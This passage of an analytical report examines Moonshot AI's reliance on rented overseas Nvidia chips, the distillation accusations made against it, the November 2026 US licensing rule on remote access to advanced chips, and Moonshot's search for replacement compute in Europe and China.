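The denial is plausible. Lingmeixin was offering the rental contract as security for a loan, so it had a reason to name a famous tenant, and it could have exaggerated or invented its connection to Moonshot. But a bank lent about $30 million partly because of that contract, and a bank would normally have checked it. Moonshot's name disappeared from the records after Bloomberg asked for comment. Someone may have corrected a mistake or tried to hide a real customer.

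The denial also does not rule out that Moonshot used the servers through another company, without any direct relationship with Lingmeixin. There is no evidence that it did, but this arrangement is common in computer rental, where the company that owns the hardware is often not the one that sells access to it.

Even if the documents are accurate, the deal was small for a company training models of K3's size. A B300 server normally holds eight GPUs, so 32 servers would have 256. Each B300 can perform roughly 2.25 quadrillion operations per second at 16-bit precision, and a large training run might achieve 40% of that. By the six-operations rule, training K2 on 256 B300s would take about five months, and training K3 on the same 15.5 trillion tokens would take about sixteen. Lower-precision arithmetic could cut these times by up to about half, but Moonshot would still need many more chips to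 train K4 in a reasonable time. The contract also dates from August, after K3's launch, so Moonshot can't have used these servers to train K3.

They would be more useful for inference or for smaller experiments. Three servers have enough memory for one copy of K3 at two bytes per parameter, so 32 could hold about ten copies. That would have helped a company that had just turned away new subscribers.

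Bloomberg estimated the price at about 350% more than the going rate in the United States. If the lease ran for one year, Moonshot would have paid about $28.90 per chip-hour, compared with the $7.72 that one index listed for a B300 at the end of October. If someone did sign a contract at that price, it would mean that Moonshot, or whoever rented the servers, could not find enough suitable capacity for less. The price difference also shows why a Chinese developer might prefer to rent abroad.

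Smuggled chips are common enough in China to make such a deal believable. Stan noted that SemiAnalysis estimates hundreds of thousands of restricted Nvidia chips have entered the country. If some Chinese data centres can offer Blackwell chips, Moonshot could replace part of its overseas capacity with capacity in China, but it would pay much more and risk further US action.

### How much of the overseas dependence is documented

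On 26 November, Reuters cited an anonymous source who said that Moonshot rents its training compute and prefers overseas providers. This is the most direct evidence for the dependence on rented overseas compute behind the twelve-month forecast. The forecast appeared in the same story, however, so the source's account can't independently confirm it.

It also doesn't fully match Kratsios's claim that Moonshot "acquired" GB300 servers. If Moonshot rents all the chips it trains on, the acquired servers were for something else, a partner bought them on its behalf, or one of the two accounts is wrong. Whether Moonshot rents or acquired the servers matters because the US rule could cut off a rented cluster through the cloud provider, while a server Moonshot already controls in China would keep running.

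No public contract, invoice or company statement shows Moonshot using a particular data centre outside China. The claim that it depends on overseas compute rests on a US official's allegation and anonymous sources. The only set of documents that names the company describes chips inside China. If the documents are genuine, those chips would make Moonshot slightly less dependent on foreign suppliers.

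The allegation is still credible. Kratsios wanted tighter controls on Moonshot, while the people who described its K4 plans and rental preferences appear to have had inside knowledge of the company, and they gave broadly similar accounts. Hess reported that by early November Moonshot was also seeking remote access to Nvidia chips in Europe. A company with enough computing power at home would have had little reason to do that. Moonshot probably used overseas Blackwell chips and wanted more of them.

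Nobody has publicly estimated what share of Moonshot's computing power was abroad. A company with 20% of its chips overseas and one with 80% could both "prefer overseas providers", but losing those chips would hurt the second much more. Whether the forecast of twelve months between major releases is realistic depends largely on this share.

### Distillation as a second source of help

Kratsios accused Moonshot of using American models as well as American chips. In the same post of 22 July, he claimed that it had distilled Anthropic's Fable model to build K3 and ran an internal platform for "large scale distillation against US models". He distinguished legitimate distillation from the covert theft of American technology. Jacob Helberg, a US under secretary of state, repeated the accusation and called the alleged distillation "a heist".

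Distillation can partly replace computing power because the other company's chips produce the answers. Without it, the developer's own model might have to attempt the same task many times before finding a good solution, using the developer's chips each time. Distillation saves the most computing power in the later rounds of training, where a model practises programming or long tasks. The main training run still needs trillions of tokens of ordinary text, more than distillation can easily supply.

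In September 2026 Anthropic counted nearly 200 million exchanges with its models (each a question and its answer) that it classified as suspect and attributed to several Chinese developers. The total doesn't show Moonshot's share. If each exchange contained 2,000 tokens, they would total nearly 400 billion tokens, or about 2.6% of the text that Moonshot used for K2's main training run. That is a small amount for pretraining but a large one for later training stages, where far fewer good examples can change how a model behaves. OpenAI has made a similar accusation against Chinese developers. Both companies can see their own traffic, which outsiders can't, but they also compete with the companies they accuse.

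Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) provides evidence from outside the American laboratories. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, corporate disclosures, recruitment notices and government documents. It found that Chinese organisations were using the output of leading American models in increasingly sophisticated ways to train domestic rivals, partly to make up for restricted access to chips. This makes it more plausible that any given Chinese developer trains its models this way. Reuters also noted that distillation is not illegal and is common in other countries.

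The specific claim that K3 incorporated Fable's output is weaker. Kratsios presented no evidence for it, according to Chow (2026), in *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*, and AI researchers disagreed about whether the release dates left enough time for this. Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, mocked the accusation on X, writing that Fable had gone public on 1 July and K3 on 15 July, and that training a new frontier model in fifteen days deserved a Guinness World Record.

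Xian's argument works well against the idea that Moonshot built K3 from Fable's answers, because two weeks is far too short for the main training run of a 2.8-trillion-parameter model. But a developer can add distilled examples in the last stage of training, and a short final round might fit in that time. Moonshot would also have had longer if it had access to Fable before 1 July. The argument doesn't apply to older American models, and Kratsios's claim about an internal platform covered US models generally.

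Other critics questioned whether distillation is theft. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*, reported that several AI experts called the accusations "political" and "reckless", and pointed out that nobody holds copyright in a model's output. Their argument has no bearing on whether Moonshot used distillation or how much computing power it saved.

Moonshot attributes K3's gains to the model's architecture. Huang Zhenxin, who runs the corporate business, told reporters this on 21 July, a day before Kratsios's post, so he was responding to earlier suspicions and not to the White House. Yutong Zhang, the company's president, had earlier said at the World Economic Forum that the lack of computing power "forced us to focus on fundamental research and efficiency", Fortune reported.

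There is good evidence for this work. Yang Zhilin, the chief executive, gave a technical talk at Nvidia's GTC conference in San Jose in March 2026, four months before K3. DIGITIMES's *Kimi K3 surge traces to Moonshot AI's GTC roadmap* (2026) reviewed the talk and concluded that K3 resulted from months of work on architecture and training techniques. Moonshot had also tested one of K3's main components in a smaller model as early as October 2025. A developer can't copy this kind of architecture by distilling Fable, because a model's answers don't reveal how its layers are built.

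However, a new architecture doesn't rule out distillation. Moonshot could have designed an efficient network and then trained it partly on answers from American models. Huang denied that K3 was a distilled copy of existing models, which is a narrower claim than that Moonshot used no output from American models. On the public evidence, Moonshot's own research explains much of K3's efficiency, while distillation could account for anything from none of the later training to a substantial part of it.

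## 19 November 2026: the US rule on renting advanced chips abroad

On 19 November 2026 the United States began requiring licences for advanced chips in foreign data centres that give Chinese companies large amounts of computing power over the internet. The requirement applies to Moonshot's suppliers rather than to Moonshot, and only above the equivalent of about 200 Nvidia B300 chips. Data centres that already served Chinese companies have until about 17 February 2027 to get a licence. Reuters reported Moonshot's forecast a week after the licensing requirement began, when the rule had not yet forced any existing supplier to stop serving the company.

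### Why renting was legal

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces export controls, long treated computing over a network as a service outside its rules. It took this position in an advisory opinion in January 2009 and confirmed it in 2014, according to a client alert from the law firm Wiley, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS likewise held that no export took place if a foreign customer used a program on an American server but could not download it.

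These opinions became much more important after 7 October 2022, when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted the export of advanced computing chips to China. A few months later, its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) extended the restrictions to Macau. A Chinese company could still buy the chips through a subsidiary in another country, so in November 2023 BIS began requiring a licence for exports to any company, wherever it was located, whose headquarters or ultimate parent was in China. But this requirement applied to the company that received the chips. A Chinese developer that only logged in to chips owned by a Thai or Malaysian company had received nothing that needed a licence.

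In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS issued its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. It would have created a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips, with countries sorted into tiers, and controlled the weights of some AI models. Industry and several US allies protested, and in May 2025 the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule.

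Companies could read that announcement as a sign that BIS would also stop enforcing the November 2023 requirement on Chinese subsidiaries. NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* (2026) reported that Nvidia's best chips may have gone to such subsidiaries, in places like Malaysia, for almost a year. Nobody has established how many, but Tom's Hardware's *US closes loophole that allowed Chinese-owned subsidiaries located outside China to buy* (2026) relayed a claim of hundreds of thousands and suggested that the loophole could help explain a 366% rise in AI chip shipments to Malaysia.

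BIS tried to end the confusion on 31 May 2026 with its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), which confirmed that exports to Chinese-headquartered companies abroad needed a licence. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* (2026) explained that the 2023 requirement had remained in force throughout. NTD reported that the guidance did not make data centres switch off chips they already had. The guidance also did not restrict renting. Moonshot launched K3 six weeks after the guidance.

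BIS released the rule on 16 November, a few days after The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* had reported that it was nearly ready. It is an interim final rule, so it takes effect before the public comments on it. The agency's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), described the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. In *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, Stan (2026) quoted a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations as saying, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." BIS will still handle the licence applications, and it is unclear how much say the other two bodies will have.

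### Who needs a licence

The new restriction is section 744.24 of the US export regulations. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which contains it, refers to "super intelligence" or "SI" where most people would write "AI", because an executive order changed the official term. A supplier needs a licence when four conditions hold together:

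- The supplier exports an advanced chip or a server containing one, re-exports it from one foreign country to another, or transfers it within a foreign country.
- The supplier knows that the item will go into a data centre that provides remote access, anywhere in the world.
- The customers with that access include companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, a group of more than 20 that includes China.
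- The access amounts to more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP), the BIS measure of a chip's power.

Because of the first condition, the rule affects Moonshot only indirectly. The headline of a TMTPost analysis in the Chinese trade press, *美国纳管AI算力远程获取，海外数据中心出租算力将须许可*, translates roughly as saying that overseas data centres will need a licence to rent out computing power. That is roughly the practical result, but legally the licence is for moving the hardware or changing its use. Moonshot can't itself apply for the right to log in, so it depends on a chip seller or data centre operator that is willing to apply.

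In the export regulations, "knowledge" includes being aware that something is highly probable, as well as being certain of it. Officials can infer knowledge when someone deliberately avoids finding out, so a seller can't protect itself by never asking who will use the chips. The rule also requires chip exporters and data centres to investigate their customers, including any direct or indirect owners in the restricted countries.

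The third condition depends on where the customer is headquartered, not on where the data centre is, so a data centre in Japan or Norway can come under the rule because of its customers. The rule is therefore much wider than the restriction on data centres in arms-embargoed countries described in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026). Renting through a subsidiary in Singapore would not help Moonshot, because the subsidiary's ultimate parent would still be headquartered in Beijing.

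The US can regulate a chip in a third country under the foreign direct product rule, an older provision that extends US export law to certain goods made abroad with American technology. The November rule keeps that provision's worldwide scope for advanced chips, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Foreign-made products with only a small share of controlled American parts are often exempt from US export law, but the November rule removes that exemption for a server that a company knows will go to a restricted data centre.

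For example, suppose a Japanese company is buying 1,000 B300 chips for a data centre and has agreed to rent 300 of them to Moonshot. At 60,000 TPP each, the 300 chips total 18 million TPP, so a seller who knows about the agreement needs a licence. If Moonshot were renting 150, the total would be 9 million, and section 744.24 would not apply.

Suppose Moonshot rents those 150 chips and another 100 at the company's second site. Each site stays under the threshold if the two are separate, but the rule adds "linked data centers" together, and the total of 15 million exceeds the threshold. Morrison Foerster explains that sites are linked when a network lets them share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a single whole. This definition hinders training more than inference, because the fast connections that a training run needs would almost certainly make the sites linked.

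The rule also covers later changes of use. If the Japanese company bought its chips for local customers and a year later wanted to switch 300 of them to Moonshot, it would need a licence to do so. So would a company that bought the chips second-hand and had no part in the original export. Without this provision, an operator could import chips for an innocent purpose and then rent them to anyone.

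The rule is less clear about how to count several Chinese customers at one site. Its introduction refers to computing power for "companies" in one place and for "an entity" in another. Under the first reading, an operator would add up the computing power of all its customers from the restricted countries, so Moonshot could lose access because a bigger Chinese company rents chips in the same building. Under the second, each customer would have its own allowance. Morrison Foerster identified the threshold and the counting method as key issues for companies to raise in their comments.

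The main exception is for commercial recommender systems, the software that selects products for an online shopper or videos for a social media user. According to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026), customers must use the access only for this purpose, and reporting requirements apply. A Chinese retailer or video platform could benefit from the exception, but Moonshot could not, because it sells a chatbot, a programming tool and access to language models.

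The rule has no corresponding exception for inference. The Bureau of Industry and Security justified the threshold as a level of computing power that companies could use for "training or running" advanced models. Moonshot therefore can't keep a large foreign cluster by promising to use it only to answer users.

### The threshold in chips

A chip's TPP is how many trillion operations it can perform per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. Chips work faster with shorter numbers, and BIS uses whichever length gives the highest TPP. The table uses the speeds usually quoted for Nvidia's chips.

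| Chip | Trillions of operations per second | Bits | TPP per chip | Most chips under the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1,979 | 8 | 15,832 | 757 |
| B200 | 4,500 | 8 | 36,000 | 333 |
| B300 | 15,000 | 4 | 60,000 | 200 |

For the H100, 12,000,000 divided by 15,832 is 757.96, so the 758th chip exceeds the threshold. 200 B300s total exactly 12,000,000, which is still allowed because the rule applies only above that figure. The B300 speed is for the fastest version of the chip, and a few more of a slower version would be allowed. A January 2026 rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) supports the H100 value by giving the H200, which has the same processor but more memory, as an example of a chip with a TPP under 21,000.

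Two hundred B300s fill 25 ordinary servers with eight chips each. Nvidia sells the related GB300 in racks of 72, so a customer could rent two full racks but not three. The disputed Qingyang lease covers about 256 B300s with a combined TPP of 15.4 million, so a rental of that size abroad would exceed the threshold.

The way BIS calculates TPP makes the limit stricter for the newest chips. The B300's high rating comes from 4-bit arithmetic, but developers do much of their training with 16-bit or 8-bit numbers. At 16 bits, a B300 performs about 2,250 trillion operations per second and an H100 about 990 trillion. Groups of 757 H100s and 200 B300s are both just within the limit, but the H100s can perform roughly 750 quadrillion 16-bit operations per second and the B300s only 450 quadrillion. Moonshot could therefore get about two-thirds more computing power for 16-bit training under the threshold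 by renting the older chip.

Even so, the permitted amount is small for a company that builds models with trillions of parameters. Under the same assumptions as for the Qingyang servers, training a model of K3's size on 15.5 trillion tokens would take about twelve months on 757 H100s or about twenty months on 200 B300s. K2 would take nearly four months on the H100s or over six on the B300s. The allowance is more useful for inference, since either set of chips could hold about ten copies of K3 in memory, and for running many smaller experiments.

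A developer could in principle rent just under the limit from several unrelated operators. Ten such rentals would provide enough inference capacity for perhaps a hundred copies of K3. Training K4 across them would require fast links between the data centres, which would make them count as one.

### The five countries

The second part of the rule now requires suppliers to get a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them within those countries, whoever uses them. The Commerce Department considers these countries to have a higher than normal risk of diversion, in which a buyer passes the chips on to someone who could not legally have bought them. The Secretary of Commerce can add more countries.

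This requirement has no TPP threshold like the one for remote access. A Malaysian company needs a licence for a new shipment of covered chips even if all its customers are Malaysian. Companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt from this requirement if the exporter or other supplier reports the transactions. Stan described the reports as monthly.

Both parts of the rule can apply when the customer is Chinese. An American cloud company with a data centre in Malaysia can bring in chips without the country licence, but section 744.24 still applies if it rents more than the threshold to Moonshot. A Malaysian operator doing the same would have to meet both requirements. Thailand, where a White House official alleged in July that Moonshot had used GB300s, is also on the list.

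The five-country requirement could hurt Moonshot even at data centres that never exceed the threshold. If local operators get fewer new chips, they will have less capacity to rent, and they may favour other customers over small ones from China. The rule makes it harder to expand in a region that Chinese companies used for several reasons, including its closeness to China and, until May 2026, the apparent freedom of their subsidiaries there to buy chips.

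A third part of the rule requires factories that make advanced chips to presume that a chip is a restricted data-centre product unless they have evidence otherwise. BIS left fewer ways to overcome this presumption when the designer or its parent company is in a country to which AI chip exports need a licence. This doesn't affect Moonshot's existing rentals, but it could limit the supply of alternatives to Nvidia if Chinese designers want foreign factories to make their chips.

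### Why access did not end on 19 November

A data centre that was already providing computing power above the threshold to Chinese companies must get a licence within 90 days of 19 November, by 17 February 2027, to continue. An operator that continues without one will "face future export restrictions". This sanction is weaker than an immediate order to disconnect the customer because it mainly threatens the operator's future supply of American technology. But a data centre company that wants to buy Nvidia's next generation of chips has much more to lose from such restrictions than from giving up one tenant. An operator with no plans to expand might keep the tenant without a licence.

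The grace period covers only existing services. If an operator adds chips for Moonshot after 19 November, the licence requirement applies immediately, apart from a conditional 30-day allowance for shipments already on their way. On the old six-month schedule, Moonshot would release K4 in mid-January 2027, about a month before existing rentals come under pressure, so the model's main training run should be finished by then. If the rule delays K4 beyond January, it is more likely because Moonshot was still waiting for the additional Blackwell chips it was reportedly seeking in July, or because suppliers withdrew early.

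Suppliers have good reasons to withdraw early. A licence application takes staff time and legal fees, requires the supplier to disclose its Chinese customers to the US government, and may fail. A supplier that expects a refusal can use the 90 days to find a new tenant instead of applying. Moonshot could therefore lose some of its chips well before February and others later, depending on the supplier and the contract.

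BIS will review applications case by case, which is more favourable to applicants than a presumption of denial, where they should expect refusal. BIS adopted the same policy in January 2026 for direct exports to China of chips below 21,000 TPP and a certain memory speed, provided the applicant meets several conditions. Those exports had previously faced a presumption of denial. The Blackwell chips in the table are far above the TPP limit, but the November rule allows case-by-case review for an operator renting them to a Chinese company from abroad.

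A company like Moonshot should probably not expect much from this. The stated purpose of section 744.24 is to make it harder for companies in the restricted countries to train advanced models with American chips, and training advanced models is Moonshot's business. The White House had also accused the company by name in July. An operator whose Chinese customer runs a hospital system or designs car parts would have a stronger application. No public record yet shows how BIS has decided any application, so the chances are a matter of judgement.

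The rule could also change, since the public can comment on it until 19 January 2027. Data centre companies may ask for a higher threshold, a clearer definition of linked sites or more time. BIS does not have to make any of these changes, and the comment period closes only four weeks before the deadline for existing services. Operators therefore can't safely wait for a revised version before deciding what to do with their Chinese customers.

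The rule could therefore lead to Moonshot's condition, the loss of all overseas access, but would not do so automatically. The company could lose its large clusters and keep several small ones. It could also keep a large one if a supplier obtained a licence or broke the rule without being noticed.

### Past rentals and enforcement

Morrison Foerster reported that the rule also makes "significant but contestable assertions" about the legal status of data centre deployments before the rule in which Chinese companies had remote access. If BIS considers that some past rentals were already illegal, an operator that gets a licence for future rentals could still be penalised for what it did in 2025 or early 2026.

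The obvious defence is the advisory opinions of 2009 and 2014, in which BIS told companies that providing computing capacity over a network was not subject to its regulations. Wiley's lawyers concluded that US export controls had not barred data centres from offering such access before November 2026. The defence is weaker if a Chinese company effectively owned or controlled the hardware and used a local firm as a front, because exporting the hardware might then have needed a licence under the 2023 requirement. A court could treat such an arrangement very differently from an ordinary hourly rental.

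The legal claim is untested, but it can still change how operators behave. An operator that has rented Blackwell chips to a Chinese developer must now decide whether to apply for a licence, which would give a record of that relationship to the agency that may penalise the operator. Some may prefer to end the contract quietly, so Moonshot could also lose chips without any official decision against it.

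Enforcing the rule will be difficult. Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) questioned how the government had chosen the countries, whether it had the capacity to enforce the controls, and what compliance would cost. The first practical problem is identifying the customer, because the owner of the chips may rent them to a cloud company, which rents them to a second company, which sells access to a developer in Beijing. Inspectors can count a shipment of servers, but the evidence of remote access is in contracts, payment records and network logs held by the operator and its resellers.

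The rule covers indirect access, so using an intermediary does not make such an arrangement legal. But the US government can enforce the rule only if it discovers the arrangement. If the claim about hundreds of thousands of chips is even roughly right, the government's record before November is not encouraging, since those were physical exports, which are easier to trace than rentals. Another example is Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company. Johnson cited reports that some of the chips in its deals with Nvidia may have been sent to China.

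The government does have some means of pressure. Nvidia and the large server makers want to keep their export privileges, so they have a strong reason to question suspicious buyers. The Commerce Department will also watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and it said it could respond with import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower status in the US export control system. It can put individual companies on the Entity List, which makes it illegal to supply them with American technology without a licence. These threats should deter a large data centre company more than a small one set up for a single deal.

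Moonshot would also find evasion harder than a less prominent company would. US officials already suspect it, journalists have looked into its servers, and it is preparing to list in Hong Kong. A supplier secretly renting chips to Moonshot would take a larger risk than if the customer were an unknown start-up, and would probably charge more.

### First reactions

China objected the day after the rule's release. Its Commerce Ministry warned of unspecified countermeasures if the United States acted unilaterally, and Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said China would "do what is necessary" to protect its rights, EconoTimes reported. Countermeasures could raise the cost of the policy for American companies, but they would help Moonshot get chips only if they led Washington to relax the rule or grant more licences.

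John Moolenaar, who chairs the House of Representatives committee on China, welcomed the rule as "an important step in keeping chips out of ill-intentioned hands" (Select Committee on the CCP, *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting*, 2026). His support makes the administration less likely to weaken the rule soon. If it granted many licences to Chinese AI developers, it would have to explain that decision to a committee that had praised it for closing the loophole.

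Data centre operators in South-East Asia now have a financial reason to look for American customers. Chips for an end user headquartered in the United States do not need the country licence, so an operator in Malaysia or Thailand with an American tenant can expand faster than one with local or Chinese tenants. Once an operator signs a long contract with an American company, those chips are no longer available to Moonshot, even if BIS later changes its policy.

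If foreign data centres lose Chinese tenants, they will have spare chips, which should push rental prices down outside China unless other customers take them quickly. Inside China the rule should push prices up, as companies that used to rent abroad compete for a limited domestic supply. The price in the disputed Qingyang documents was already several times the going rate abroad. A wider gap would make it more expensive for Moonshot to replace chips rented abroad with chips in China, and more profitable for others to smuggle chips or disguise a customer.

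## November and December 2026: the search for replacement computing power

By early December 2026, Moonshot had given up a planned source of Blackwell chips in Indonesia and was looking for replacements in Europe and China. European data centres have chips that suit training, but a large rental there requires a US licence. Chinese chips are slower, harder to program and in short supply. Moonshot's best fallback may be a cluster of about 20,000 Nvidia chips that it reportedly uses through Alibaba, if those chips are in China.

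### The abandoned Indonesian deal

Moonshot scrapped a $150 million deal to use Blackwell chips through a data centre in Indonesia in the week the US released its rule, according to two people cited in The Information's *China's Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*. This is the most specific evidence so far that the rule has changed Moonshot's plans.

The number of chips is not public, but the price allows a rough estimate. At the late-October index price of $7.72 an hour for a B300, $150 million would rent about 2,200 chips for one year or 740 for three. Both numbers are far above the rule's limit of about 200 B300s. Under the same assumptions as for the Qingyang servers, 2,200 B300s could train a model of K3's size on 15.5 trillion tokens in about eight weeks, so the deal may have been large enough for K4's main training run.

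Moonshot seems to have dropped the deal without waiting for a licensing decision, which would make sense if it expected a refusal. Indonesia is also one of the five countries where most new shipments of advanced chips need a licence regardless of the customer, so a local operator would have had to meet two requirements to serve Moonshot.

### Europe

Moonshot had started looking in Europe before the rule came out. On 5 November, Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers* relayed a CNBC report that the company was in talks with at least one European data centre to lease clusters of 8,000 or more Nvidia GPUs. Moonshot wanted the GPUs mainly for inference but was also interested in training capacity.

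A cluster of that size would be more than enough for training. Under the usual assumptions, 8,000 B200s could train a model of K3's size on 15.5 trillion tokens in about sixteen days. If K4 needed 2.25 times as much computation, the run would take about five weeks. Moonshot wanted the chips mainly for inference, which suggests that it was still short of capacity to serve its users or had other chips in mind for training.

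At the B300 index price, 8,000 chips would cost about $540 million a year, roughly half of Moonshot's annualised revenue in August. B200s are older and should be cheaper, and large customers usually negotiate a discount, but a cluster like this would still have been one of the company's biggest expenses.

The rule applies in Europe because it depends on where the customer has its headquarters. 8,000 B200s at 36,000 TPP each total 288 million TPP, which is 24 times the threshold, and 8,000 B300s would be 40 times the threshold. A European operator therefore needs a licence for the plan CNBC described, and would not get the 90-day grace period because the service would be new.

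To stay within the threshold, Moonshot would have to spread the 8,000 B200s over 25 unconnected sites, which could work for inference but not for K4's main training run.

ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, had already rented computing power on a large scale in Europe. Morales (2026) reported in *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips* that it used the chips at a Norwegian data centre run by Nscale, a British company. The official customer was Spring, a ByteDance subsidiary in Singapore, which provided 73% of Nscale's revenue in 2025. Two thousand B200s total 72 million TPP, six times the new threshold, so this arrangement would now need a licence even with a Singapore subsidiary as the customer.

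Reuters reported on 26 November that Moonshot had stepped up its efforts in Europe, even though the rule was already in force. The company may think a licence is more likely there, since no European country is on the list of five. It may also be looking for small rentals below the threshold, or for operators willing to take a risk. Reuters did not report that Moonshot had signed any agreements.

### Nvidia's own limits on cloud companies

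Even where the US rule would allow a rental, Nvidia and its resellers may prevent it. Nvidia depends on neoclouds, companies that buy its chips and rent them out, but it can refuse to supply them.

At the beginning of November, before the rule, Nvidia was requiring its cloud partners to provide at least 51% of their services to companies unconnected with China, according to ServerNews' *NVIDIA ограничила сотрудничество облачных провайдеров с Китаем* (2026), a Russian summary of a Financial Times report. The requirement applied worldwide. Nvidia published no document about it, and its sales teams and regional offices told customers orally. A company like Nscale, which got 73% of its revenue from one Chinese customer, would probably have had trouble meeting the requirement.

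Some sellers of Nvidia chips went further after the rule took effect. They would not supply GPUs to a neocloud that planned to rent any of the capacity to Chinese companies, according to a CNBC report relayed in *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026). CNBC cited two anonymous sources, and it is unclear how many sellers have adopted the condition. Nvidia also began asking neoclouds, before allocating chips, for lists of their customers and the capacity each needs, according to *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026), which summarised a report by The Information.

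The sellers' condition could matter more than the rule for small rentals. The rule lets Moonshot rent up to 333 B200s at a site without needing a licence, but a seller that accepts no Chinese customers would not supply any. The condition influences only operators that want more chips, so Moonshot's most likely partners are those that already have enough.

Chips have become easier to find outside China. Thousands of B300s came up for resale after 19 November, many of them originally meant for data centres serving Chinese companies, and B300 rental prices fell by about 7% in a month, Stan reported. Moonshot can't benefit much, because the licence requirement also covers second-hand chips.

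### How fast Chinese chips are

Reuters reported that Moonshot plans to ask Chinese chipmakers about using their chips to train models. Huawei is the largest of these chipmakers, and its Ascend 950 is the main Chinese AI chip of 2026. It comes in two versions with the same processor but different memory. The table compares both versions with two Nvidia chips, the H100 from 2022 and the B300.

| Chip | Trillions of 8-bit operations per second | Memory | Memory speed |
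|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 1,979 | 80 GB | 3.4 TB/s |
| Nvidia B300 | 4,500 | 288 GB | 8 TB/s |
| Ascend 950PR | 1,000 | 128 GB | 1.6 TB/s |
| Ascend 950DT | 1,000 | up to 144 GB | 4 TB/s |

Huawei designed the 950PR for prefill, the first stage of inference, in which the model reads the user's text. Prefill takes a lot of arithmetic but needs less memory bandwidth than the next stage, decode, in which the model writes its answer token by token and rereads its active parameters from memory for each one. Forrester's *Huawei Connect 2025* lists the 950DT, which has faster memory, as the version for decode and training. Huawei planned to release it in the last quarter of 2026, just as Moonshot began looking for replacements.

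Moonshot would need about 36,000 950DTs to match the 8-bit computing speed of the 8,000 B200s it wanted in Europe. The research group Epoch AI assumes a 950DT costs around $20,000, which would make the total $720 million. It estimates that a B300 costs about $40,000, so 8,000 B300s, which would be at least as fast as the B200s, would cost $320 million.

Chinese coverage has been more enthusiastic. TrendForce, a market research firm, relayed an analysis that called the 950PR a milestone for the Chinese industry because it delivers nearly three times the computing power of Nvidia's H20. But Nvidia deliberately made the H20 slow so it could sell the chip in China under earlier US limits. The H20's memory, at about 4 terabytes per second, is also much faster than the 950PR's, so the Huawei chip should be better at prefill and worse at decode.

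### How many chips China can make

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce about 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, compared with 5.9 million AI chips from Nvidia. The gap in computing power is far wider because Nvidia's chips are much faster. Huawei's output is equivalent to about 880,000 H100s, less than 4% of Nvidia's 23 million.

The main obstacle is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacks of memory chips placed right beside the processor. The short distance allows thousands of connections, so data moves very quickly. Training uses memory heavily because the chip has to store the results of each layer, then read them back to calculate how to adjust the parameters. If the memory is slow, the processor is idle much of the time.

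China's largest memory maker, CXMT, began 2026 making too little HBM for hundreds of thousands of chips. Chinese companies had stockpiled about 13 million foreign HBM stacks before US controls took effect, but Epoch AI expects them to run out in 2026. Its estimate of this year's Ascend production shows how much depends on the memory:

| Chip | Units in 2026 | Source of the memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory, probably Chinese |
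| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled |
| Ascend 950DT | 320,000 | Chinese HBM for 240,000, smuggled for 80,000 |

Half of the chips are therefore 950PRs, which are poorly suited to training. Epoch AI's totals imply that a 910C, Huawei's best chip of 2025, is worth about 0.8 of an H100 for 16-bit arithmetic. A 950 would be worth only about half an H100 if its 16-bit speed is half its 8-bit speed, as is usual. But Huawei can't make many more 910Cs once the foreign memory runs out.

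Processors are a smaller problem than memory. In 2025, SemiAnalysis forecast that SMIC, the Chinese company that manufactures them, could process 60,000 advanced wafers (the silicon discs that are cut into chips) a month in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. Ascend production needed at most 20,000 a month in SemiAnalysis's baseline scenario.

However, SMIC takes about eight months to turn a new wafer into a finished Ascend chip, compared with about three months for similar processes at the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, according to JP Morgan estimates reported by Tom's Hardware. If Moonshot's interest led Huawei to start extra wafers in December 2026, the chips would be ready around August 2027, later than the delayed release date Moonshot fears for K4. For K4, Moonshot needs chips that already exist or are in production, and other Chinese companies want those too.

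Cambricon, Biren, Baidu and Alibaba are expanding production of their own AI chips, but Epoch AI puts Huawei's share of China's domestic AI computing production at 80%, which would leave the others with the equivalent of about 220,000 H100s in 2026. They also compete with Huawei for Chinese HBM. Alibaba's chips could still be a practical option for Moonshot, because Alibaba is one of its largest investors and already supplies it with computing power.

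### Linking the chips together

The chips in a large training run have to exchange results at every step. In a mixture-of-experts model, they also have to send each token to the chips that hold its experts, then bring the results back. If the links between chips are too slow, even fast chips can sit idle waiting for data.

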